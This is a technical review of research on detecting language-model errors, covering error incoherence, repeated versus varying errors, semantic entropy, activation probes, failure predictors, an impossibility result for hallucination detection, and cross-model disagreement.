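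Ten identical wrong answers have an incoherence of 0, as one would expect. But when all the wrong runs pick the same option, incoherence equals the share of right answers, so a model that is right nine times in ten has an incoherence of 0.9, higher than that of a model that guesses at random. For a whole set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors, so the questions a model usually gets wrong count most.

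They computed three variants of this split. Most of their main results use a different variant from the one above, with the log penalty (−log of the probability given to the right option) and a geometric average instead of an ordinary one. A probability of zero would make the penalty infinite, so they first add 10⁻¹² to every probability. With this variant, the six-and-four example has an incoherence above 0.99 instead of 0.60.

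The remaining variant scores each answer as right or wrong. Its bias is 0 if the model's most common answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. Variance can then reduce the error, because when the most common answer is wrong, a run that gives a different answer may be right. Bias and variance no longer add up to the total error across questions, so Hägele and colleagues did not compute incoherence for this variant. They found similar trends in the other two, but readers still need to know which variant was used to interpret an incoherence figure.

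### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

The experiments covered models current in summer 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included GPQA, MMLU, the programming tasks in SWE-bench, and questionnaires about AI safety. For SWE-bench, the list of 1s and 0s recorded which software tests the model's code passed. Each question had at least 30 runs. On GPQA and MMLU, the runs used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three runs per set, so some of the measured variance comes from changes in the prompt.

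The most robust result was that incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning. This is partly because models reason longest about the questions they find hardest, but the pattern also appeared within single questions. When Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each GPQA question at the median length, the longer half was much more incoherent, though about as accurate. A larger reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long chain of reasoning on a given question is therefore a sign that the answer may change on another run, but raising the reasoning budget does not seem to cause the incoherence.

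The relation between model size and incoherence was mixed. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but somewhat more incoherent on the hardest group, though the latter trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 did not. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained tiny models, with up to five million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

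With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging the probabilities from E runs divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. In the six-and-four example, averaging four runs would reduce the variance to 0.12 and leave the squared bias at 0.32, so incoherence would fall from 0.60 to 0.27. A majority vote over many runs would nearly always choose A, removing almost all of the error. But if six runs in ten chose B, the vote would nearly always be wrong.

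### A dispute over the word "incoherence"

From these results, Hägele and colleagues drew a much broader conclusion, that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics objected that the measure cannot support this. An incoherent agent ordinarily means one that works against itself or cannot stick to a plan, but incoherence here describes only how a system's errors divide between variance and bias. By this measure, a system with a tiny variance and an even smaller bias would be almost wholly incoherent even though it hardly ever failed, while a program that always printed the same wrong answer would be perfectly coherent.

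The critics also argued that the small models that imitated an optimiser were biased because they lacked ability, so their bias is weak evidence about what a capable system would aim for. They added that in most of the comparisons between model sizes, incoherence stayed the same or fell as size increased, while the abstract focused on the cases in which it rose.

Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author who had proposed the "hot mess" theory in 2023, conceded that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy. In the revised version, Hägele and colleagues write "error incoherence" and call its relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent". Sohl-Dickstein still defended the measure, arguing that the composition of error has to be measured separately because developers work much harder to reduce total error than to change its composition. If a powerful model's remaining errors are mostly variance,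 a wrong goal it pursues in one run is unlikely to recur in the next. Sohl-Dickstein also expects trends measured in today's systems to predict the errors of much stronger ones better than thought experiments do.

The critics seem right about the word, since part of the paper's evidence is a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by how well their behaviour fits a single set of goals, which is different from giving the same answer twice. The narrower meaning, giving the same answer each time, is enough for question answering. When the correct answers are known, the split separates the error that averaging over runs can reduce from the error that it can't.

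### Errors that survive fifteen repetitions

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted repeated errors. They took each model's answer at temperature zero and, if it was wrong, drew fifteen more at temperature 0.5. If all sixteen answers had the same meaning, they classed the mistake as a repeated error, which they call a "self-consistent error". Otherwise, it was a varying error. They tested nine models, from Qwen2.5 (3 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), on trivia and on a set of science questions called SciQ. Larger models made markedly fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more.

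Whether an error counts as varying or repeated depends on the temperature and the number of samples. Suppose a one-word wrong answer has a probability of 0.80 at temperature 1 and one other answer has the remaining 0.20. At temperature 0.5 the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and there is about a 40% chance that all fifteen samples will give it. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted as repeated would therefore have varied at a higher temperature or with more samples.

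They then tested several ways of detecting each kind of error, using equal numbers of both and the same number of right answers for comparison. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the AUROCs were:

| Score | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on trivia | 0.91 | 0.73 |

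Semantic entropy's fall to 0.46 follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues defined repeated errors, which they selected because the samples agreed. Right answers can at best tie with these errors, and a right answer whose samples vary a little is scored as less reliable than the error. The results for the other scores are more informative because the selection did not force them to fall. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, kept more of its accuracy than the other scores, but it was also much worse at telling repeated errors from right answers.

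Asking a model the same question again can expose an error that changes from run to run. An error that repeats is hard to tell apart from a fact the model has learned well, because the model gives both every time and usually assigns both a high probability.

These figures also help to explain why studies of semantic entropy report such different results. An AUROC for all errors together is an average over the wrong answers. If a share r of the errors are repeated, and the right answers are comparable, it is about

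(1 − r) × 0.88 + r × 0.46

This gives 0.84 if one error in ten is repeated and 0.67 if half are. If larger models make fewer varying errors but just as many repeated ones, r rises, and semantic entropy becomes worse at detecting their errors even though they make fewer overall.

### Whether the findings on scale conflict

Tan and colleagues found that increasing model size removes errors that vary from run to run and leaves those that repeat, which should make the remaining errors less incoherent. Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence sometimes rises with model size. Both findings can be true because incoherence depends on which errors the improvement removes.

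Suppose an easy set has 100 questions. A small model answers each of 90 questions correctly in 80% of runs, and a larger model does so in 98%. Both give the same wrong answer to the other ten questions in every run. On a hard set, the small model answers each question correctly in 10% of runs and the larger one in 50%, and all the wrong answers to a given question are the same.

| | Incoherence, small model | Incoherence, larger model |
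|---|---|---|
| Easy set | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Hard set | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The larger model is better on both sets. On the easy set, it has nearly eliminated the errors that vary from run to run, so most of its remaining errors come from the ten questions it repeatedly gets wrong. On the hard set, it is sometimes right where the smaller model was almost always wrong, and this improvement raises its measured incoherence because its answers now vary between right and wrong.

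The actual results fit this explanation fairly well. SciQ and trivia are comparatively easy for large models, and Hägele and colleagues also found that incoherence fell with model size on easy questions. The studies differed in other ways too. Tan and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and tested models without special training in reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues varied the worked examples and mostly used reasoning models. Nobody seems to have applied both measures to the same answers, so the explanation remains untested.

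*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* finds that Qwen3 models' wrong answers to a problem are more likely to repeat when the models reason first. The paper tests each model with reasoning switched on and off, draws eight answers per problem, and calculates the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. This chance was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five question sets. On GPQA, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 in the smaller model. It also rose in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, so the increase is not explained by a change in which problems the model got wrong.

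This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that longer reasoning goes with more scattered errors. Switching reasoning on is a different change from reasoning for longer than usual, and the two findings use different measures. Incoherence takes right answers into account, whereas the measure here uses only the wrong ones. A model that is right in half its runs and gives the same wrong answer in the other half has an incoherence of 0.5, even though its wrong answers agree perfectly.

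Reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right, from 37% to 14%. This is a mixed result for flagging errors, because there are fewer of them but those that remain agree with each other more often. On a set of mathematics problems, agreement between samples from the smaller Qwen3 model had an AUROC of 0.95 without reasoning and 0.92 with it.

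### Errors made with near-certainty

A repeated error is most dangerous when the other confidence scores are also high. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and the post-trained version of each, then counted the wrong answers with a length-normalised probability of at least 0.95. Post-training multiplied the number of these errors by 10 to 35. In Qwen3-8B, they rose from 50 to 1,768.

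Post-training makes models more certain of all their answers, including the right ones, which partly explains these ratios. It is more useful to compare how often near-certain answers were wrong. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.95, about 3% to 4% were wrong in the base models and roughly 10% to 26% after post-training. Removing the chat format from the prompt reduced the problem, but the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as the base models.

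Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers at temperature 0.7 for each question behind these errors, and 68% of the errors recurred identically in all ten. They report that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in post-trained ones. The 0.51 figure is more plausible if it covers only the near-certain errors. If it covered all errors, it would be hard to reconcile with Tan and colleagues' results, because most of the post-trained models' wrong answers had probabilities below 0.95.

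Huang and colleagues also tried five remedies that leave the model unchanged, including cautious prompts, self-correction and repeated sampling. These removed at most about 8% of the near-certain errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers. Changing the training helped more. Preference training rewards a model for widening the gap between the probabilities of a preferred and a rejected answer. Capping that gap, with a tighter cap when the model is uncertain, reduced near-certain errors in Mistral-7B by up to 35% compared with standard preference training.

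Agreement can be just as misleading on difficult questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent on the same questions, but when its answers reached that level of agreement, the majority answer was wrong 36% of the time. Its overall accuracy was also slightly higher, so GPT-4.1's greater consistency was not evidence that it was right.

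For 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran the question (usually only two or three people), even though the participants had written their own prompts. Ding notes that a few of the questions may have a faulty answer key. The participants hadn't recorded which version of the model they used. In a smaller rerun with a known version, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than the mini model and no more accurate.

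*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a related pattern in medicine. Models that applied the same concept more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after accounting for the models' benchmark scores. Consistency is desirable when a model is right, but it also spreads a mistaken idea to every answer that depends on that idea.

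### Asking in a different way

Models sometimes give wrong answers with near certainty to questions they can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times, once at temperature zero and five times with sampling. They then asked the same questions after a short introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project, and in another, two students take a test and the text contains a few spelling mistakes. These additions made models get some of the questions wrong.

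In 10% to 40% of the resulting errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. This happened whether certainty was measured by token probabilities or by semantic entropy, and in both base and post-trained models. The two introductions tended to produce these high-certainty errors on the same questions, so the errors were not just noise. For the post-trained Mistral model on trivia, 36% of the questions with a high-certainty error under at least one introduction had one under both, compared with 8% for randomly chosen errors.

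An error like this can recur every time the same prompt is run, yet disappear when the question is asked plainly. Rewording can reveal that an answer depends on the phrasing, which resampling can't do because it changes only the random draw. Simhi and colleagues selected questions the models could answer, so their results don't show what share of all repeated errors rewording would expose.

Rewording a prompt does make a large difference on some tests. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) found more than 50% inconsistency between prompts on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, which covers medical questions. It also concludes that hallucination detection methods detect consistency, not correctness. That may be too strong for probes, which still did well above chance on Tan and colleagues' repeated errors.

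With multiple-choice questions, reordering the options is an even simpler check. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions twice and drew 50 answers for each order. GPT-4.1's majority answer referred to the same content in every order on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on only 35%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Some of the agreement between ordinary samples therefore came from the options' positions, which stay the same unless the options are reordered. Reordering can also disturb right answers. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the sample was too small to measure the drop precisely.

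### Reading a second model's activations

If a model repeats an error under every wording, the evidence against it has to come from outside. Tan and colleagues noticed that different models seldom share their repeated errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error repeatedly. They used this difference to build a cross-model probe, which works as follows:

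1. The first model answers the question, and a probe trained on its activations gives the answer an error score, s₁.
2. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer. It does not write an answer of its own.
3. Another probe, trained on the second model's activations, gives the same answer a second score, s₂.
4. The final score is (1 − λ) × s₁ + λ × s₂. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and is the value that works best on a separate set of graded answers.

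The second model only has to process the text once, so this takes far less computation than drawing ten or twenty answers from it. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, with Qwen2.5-14B as the second model, the AUROC on repeated errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Across four models and two question sets, the gains on repeated errors ranged from 0.01 to 0.08 when the probes were trained and tested on the same set, and from 0.05 to 0.10 when they were trained on one set and tested on the other. Repeated errors were still harder to find than varying ones in every case.

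The gain may come from the second model knowing more or from its making different mistakes. A comparison of second models for Qwen2.5-7B suggests that both matter.

| Second model | Its probe alone | Both probes combined | Weight on the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.825 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
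| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

The small models did worse than the original probe on their own but improved the result when combined with it, and the one from a different family helped more. With the large models, the first model's activations added little or nothing, and for Qwen2.5-72B the best weight for them was zero. A large second model therefore seems to help mainly because it contains more knowledge than the first, so it would help less when the first model is already the strongest available.

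The 9.6% figure covers all the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, including those the much larger Llama model answered correctly, so it does not show that models' errors are independent. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with each of three Claude models, looking only at GPQA questions that both models got wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 such questions, whereas their general preferences for certain options would have produced about 5 matches. The overlap was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5 and weaker for Claude Opus 4.7, and both providers' models usually gave these shared wrong answers with high agreement. All four models got the same six of the 46 questions wrong, possibly because they had learned the same misconceptions or because the answer key was wrong.

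## Predicting an error from the question or from the model's internal states

Repeated sampling and P(True) can only be used after the model has produced an answer. An earlier warning has to come from the question or from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the question. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. The activations at the last token of a question can reflect everything in the question, and they are available before the model starts to answer.

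### How to build a probe

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used about the simplest recipe there is:

1. Put many questions with known answers to the model, and grade its replies.
2. For each question, record the activations at the last token, in a range of layers.
3. In each layer, average the activations over the questions the model got right, and separately over those it got wrong. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction, w.
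4. Score a new question by how far its activations h lie along that direction, starting from the midpoint m of the two averages:

score = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

5. Keep the layer that best separates right from wrong on held-out questions, then test the probe on other question sets.

Suppose each token had only two activations, averaging (3, 2) for right answers and (1, 0) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 2) and m is (2, 1). A question with activations (3, 1) scores about 0.7, which is positive, so it resembles the questions the model gets right. The score ranks questions but is not a probability, whereas many other probes use logistic regression, which outputs one.

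Collecting the activations is most of the work. Fitting the direction took under three minutes on an ordinary processor, and a probe trained on 2,560 graded questions did as well as one trained on 48,540. Probes on early layers did poorly, and the best layer was usually between the middle and the end of the model.

The choice of token also matters. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) recorded activations at four positions, including the third token of the question as a control. A probe that worked equally well at that position would be detecting something other than the model's knowledge about the question, because the model has processed only three tokens of it by then.

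### P(IK), the chance that the model knows

Kadavath and colleagues trained a similar predictor, P(IK), in 2022. They drew 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". Under the log penalty, the best prediction for that question is 20/30, so the model learns to estimate its chance of success instead of the outcome of one draw. Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model, whereas a probe leaves it unchanged.

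The table gives results for their largest model. AUROC here measures how well P(IK) identifies the questions that the model answers correctly in more than half of its attempts.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score | AUROC, trained on the first four kinds | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
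| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained version ranked questions very well, but its probabilities were far off. On story completion, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. Broader training helped even with school mathematics, which neither version was trained on, although the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident there.

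P(IK) predicts success from any source, including luck. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 succeeds about three times in four by picking at random, an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans. Some later work uses the name P(IK) for a measurement instead of a prediction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* drew 20 answers per question and used the share that were right. This requires knowing the right answer, so it cannot flag errors in advance.

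### Probes that see only the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probe on trivia and tested it on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared it with confidence that the model stated in advance, and with a classifier that learned from the wording of the question alone. All answers came at temperature zero, so luck in the draw played almost no part. Averaging their AUROCs over the six models gives:

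| Test questions | Probe | Classifier on the question's text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| School mathematics | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text classifier was slightly better than the probe on trivia, where it could learn which topics a model tended to get wrong, but this helped little on other kinds of questions. The probe generalized much better to other factual questions. On simple sums, however, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence was better than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.84.

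None of the three could predict success on school mathematics. Probes trained on those problems did better, so the activations contain some information about success in mathematics, but along a different direction from the one that works for facts. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems, probably because they wrote out little or no working, so the result may not hold for a model that reasons at length.

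The probe's extreme scores suggest that it partly measures how familiar the subject is to the model. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, the highest scores went to Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Questions that the model answered with "I don't know" clustered at the low end, even though the prompt pressed for an answer. But familiarity doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A. A. Milne also scored very high, and the model missed his birth year by ten years.

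Prompt length can also inflate a probe's score. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a model's activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether its program will pass its tests, on 444 programming tasks. Prompt length alone predicts this better than chance, so the paper also tests probes after removing the part of each activation that can be predicted linearly from length.

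Probes can also use activations from a little later, when a model has started reasoning but has not reached an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on a model that runs text through the same layers several times. On 412 responses that had not stated an answer within the first 48 tokens of reasoning, a probe using the activations from those tokens predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier using only their text. Only 45 of the responses were wrong, so the size of the probe's advantage is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.21.

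### Predicting failures from outside the model

A company that uses a closed model can't read its activations, but it can train a separate predictor on the model's past successes and failures. The predictor can then reject a question before the model runs. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, built a benchmark for such predictors. They point out that a driving system that fails only at night can be safer than a more accurate one that fails at random, because the driver knows when to take over.

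The benchmark contains graded answers from 41 models to 11,383 hard exam questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each model with 12 simple predictors that used only the text of the question, making 492 pairs. Most pairs had an AUROC barely above chance, and the best was close to 0.7.

The main measure is the share of questions that a predictor can mark as safe. Only the questions with the highest predicted chance of success are accepted, and the cut-off is raised until the model's accuracy on them reaches a chosen level. The best pairs of model and predictor kept a large share of the questions at 80% accuracy, which isn't hard when the best model gets 75% right with no filter. The share fell sharply at 90%, and above 95% it was close to zero for every pair. Shares were lower on a different set of reasoning tasks.

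A rough calculation shows why the fall is so steep. Take a model that is right 75% of the time, and suppose that the predictor's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The share of questions it can mark as safe is then:

| Required accuracy | AUROC 0.70 | AUROC 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 92% |
| 90% | 24% | 67% |
| 95% | 3% | 42% |

An AUROC of 0.70 looks respectable, but it is of little use to someone who can tolerate one error in twenty.

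When one of the best predictors was applied to GPT-4o, it missed errors mostly on short questions that looked easy. Among GPT-4o's correct answers, it gave the lowest confidence to those on very long questions, many about law or engineering. The predictor had evidently learned a sensible measure of difficulty, but GPT-4o's errors did not always follow it. PredictaBoard also accepts predictors that read a model's activations, but none of the 12 tested did.

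### Reading the word that carries the answer

Once the model has written its answer, a probe has more to work with, and the best place to look is the answer itself. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the word that decides correctness is "Hartford". Earlier probes usually read the last token of the response, which may be a full stop. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used a language model to locate the answer within each response and read the activations there. Their AUROCs for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model were:

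| Score | Trivia | Pronoun puzzles | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Lowest token probability within the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe did about as well at the end of the question as at the end of the response, so waiting for the response helped only if the probe was applied at the answer itself. On trivia, the gain was smaller for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 0.77 at the end of the question to 0.83 at the answer.

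Orgad and colleagues also drew 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. For some kinds of error, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over the model's usual answer, including cases where the model had mostly given a wrong one. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) similarly reports that probes trained to pick the right option were consistently more accurate than the models' own choices. A model's activations can evidently contain information that the model doesn't use in its answer. Some of the gain may come from the training, though, since a probe trained on a benchmark's right answers can learn regularities of that benchmark.

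These results come from probes tested on the kind of question they were trained on. When Orgad and colleagues trained probes on one of ten datasets and tested them on another, most AUROCs stayed above 0.5, but the probes rarely did better than the lowest token probability within the answer, which needs no training. Even these results are generous, because Orgad and colleagues counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, reasoning that the signal may point the other way in a new dataset. Someone without graded answers from that dataset would not know to reverse it. Probes did carry over between sets of factual questions, and between sets of common-sense questions, so Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have separate signals of correctness for different skills.

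Other researchers have found probes that detected the wrong property. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) describes a well-known probe for true statements whose accuracy dropped to chance when the test sentences were negated. Some errors may also produce internal states that resemble those behind correct answers. If a model has learned to guess nationality from surnames, its wrong guesses come from the same kind of association as its right ones. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that errors from such misleading correlations often came with high confidence, went undetected by both confidence scores and probes, and persisted in larger models.

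Another obstacle is that companies with closed models don't release activations. *Grounding Probes* (2026) avoids this by running the closed model's output through an open model and probing the open model's activations to find claims that the supplied documents don't support. Each probe works only with the open model and layer it was trained on, and it learns to flag whatever the people who labelled its training data counted as unsupported.

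### Probes trained on disagreement

Grading thousands of answers is expensive, and a probe trained on grades may learn the peculiarities of one dataset. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) instead trained probes to predict semantic entropy, which can be calculated without knowing the right answers. For each question, they saved the activations from one answer and calculated the entropy from ten more. They then split the questions into high and low entropy, using the cutoff that made the values within each group most alike, and trained a logistic regression to tell the groups apart. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer. It can also read the last token of the question, before the model has answered, and was only slightly less accurate at predicting entropy there.

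On familiar kinds of question, these probes found errors about as well as probes trained on correctness, with average differences in AUROC of less than 0.03 either way. On unfamiliar kinds, they did better than those probes in all six comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.11. They were less accurate than semantic entropy calculated from ten fresh answers, but needed less computation.

Kossen and colleagues tested whether their probe tracked the model's uncertainty by adding a passage that contained the answer. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained with such passages. They also found that the probe probably used a shortcut on a set of biomedical questions. Many of these had yes-or-no answers, which leave little room for disagreement, so a probe could score well just by recognising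 that type of question.

These probes share semantic entropy's blind spot for repeated errors, some of which probes trained on graded answers can detect.

### Why a detector needs examples of errors

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, proved a general result about training an error detector without labelled errors. Their setup has an infinite list of possible worlds, each defined by which statements are true in it. An adversary secretly picks one world and shows the detector its true statements one at a time, eventually showing all of them. The detector can check whether a statement is true in any given world on the list, and whether the language model would produce it. It succeeds if, after some finite time, it settles permanently on the right verdict about whether the model ever produces a falsehood.

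Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can do this exactly when one can identify the true world from the same stream of statements. Computer scientists have studied that identification problem since the 1960s as a model of how a child might learn a language by hearing only correct sentences. According to *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025), this identification is impossible for essentially every interesting collection of languages that includes an infinite one.

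A small example shows the difficulty. Number all statements 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n, only the first n statements are true, and in one further world all of them are. The model under test can produce every statement. The adversary shows statement 1 repeatedly. World 1 remains possible, and in that world the model produces falsehoods, so a successful detector must eventually report errors. At that point the adversary adds statement 2 and waits for the detector to report errors again, then adds statement 3, and so on. If the detector ever stops reporting errors, the adversary adds nothing more, and the detector is wrong about the world it is in. If it keeps reporting them, every statement eventually appears, the model has made no errors at all, and the detector has raised false alarms for ever. (Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the problem with sets of multiples, such as all even numbers.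 That example doesn't work, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers shown eventually identifies the set, but the theorem does not depend on it.)

The difficulty disappears if the stream contains every statement, labelled true or false, because the detector then only has to check whether the model would produce any statement labelled false. If the model produces falsehoods, one of them eventually appears in the stream, and the detector's verdict is correct from then on.

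The proof leaves out prompts and assumes that every statement is clearly true or false, that no label is mistaken, and that time and computing power are unlimited. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications strengthen the negative result, because detection should be even harder in practice. But their detector must eventually give a perfect verdict on the model as a whole, while a useful flag only has to be right about individual answers more often than not. Semantic entropy can do that without labelled errors, but only by assuming that errors vary. The theorem rules out a method that works in every possible world without such an assumption. It is still unknown how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it can work with mistaken labels.

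### Questions that have no right answer

A model can also go wrong by answering a question that nobody could answer correctly, such as "Why did Australia make Sydney its capital?" Earlier studies, which *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) summarises, found that models often answer such questions confidently. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether a model's confidence registers the problem. Five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered ordinary questions and unanswerable ones, such as questions that call for speculation. For the smallest model, the average scores were as follows, in units where 0 is roughly the overall average and 1 is one standard deviation:

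| | Confidence from token probabilities | Probe for answerability |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separated right answers from everything else but hardly distinguished wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. The probe, which used only the question, distinguished those two but hardly separated right answers from everything else. Across the five models, a classifier trained on the confidence measures detected unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for the probe.

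The probe's figures overstate its ability, as Wagner acknowledges, because unanswerable questions in this set use different words from answerable ones. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.87. *Load-Bearing Context* addresses this problem by deleting a single example from a solvable language puzzle to make it unsolvable, so the two versions are nearly identical.

Wagner instead used 1,000 questions that people had posted on Reddit, half of which rested on a false premise. Counting words now scored only 0.59. The probes' scores fell to 0.69 to 0.73, while a simpler version that subtracted averages, like the one in *No Answer Needed*, reached 0.74 to 0.78. Confidence from token probabilities was close to useless, at 0.50 to 0.58. Asking the models whether the premise was sound scored 0.64 to 0.67 for four of them and 0.43 for the fifth, which judged nearly every premise sound. Wagner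 did not test semantic entropy, and larger models may be better at judging premises when asked.

A system that uses both signals can answer only when the question looks answerable and confidence is high. On the first set of questions, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this policy kept 12 of the 16 right answers while letting through at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most half of the wrong answers. Under the same limits, a single confidence threshold kept 5. The sample is tiny and the limits are lenient, but the difference is in the direction we would expect if the two signals measure different things.

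Simply telling a model to watch for false premises works badly. With that instruction, the Llama model challenged 74% of the false premises in the Reddit questions, but also 57% of the sound ones. When it received the instruction only for the questions that the probe found most suspicious, it challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. With equal numbers of sound and false premises, the share of challenges that were justified rose from 56% to 75%, although Wagner describes this as roughly tripling their precision. False premises are rarer in practice, at about a quarter of the questions in the Reddit collection. At that rate, about half of the challenges would be justified with the probe and 30% without it.

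## Checking an answer with a second model or an outside source

If a model answers "Sydney" every time someone asks it for the capital of Australia, asking it again won't expose the error. If a second model answers "Canberra", at least one of the two must be wrong. Comparing models can therefore expose a repeated error, as long as the second model doesn't make the same one.

The basic procedure has four steps:

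1. The first model answers the question.
2. The second model answers the same question without seeing the first answer, which might sway it.
3. A program compares the answers. For free text, a language model judges whether they mean the same thing.
4. If the answers differ, the system flags the first one.

Checking an answer with a second model takes one extra answer and one comparison, far less than the ten samples typical of semantic entropy. But a disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, so some of the flagged answers will be right. With several models, one can choose the most common answer. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), models from different families each attempted a problem once. Choosing their most common answer identified correct solutions better than a majority vote over one model's samples, by up to 20 percentage points on AIME problems.

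### Disagreement with other models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this idea into a score. They measure how similar two answers are in meaning and calculate:

self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity between the model's own answers

total = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and other models' answers

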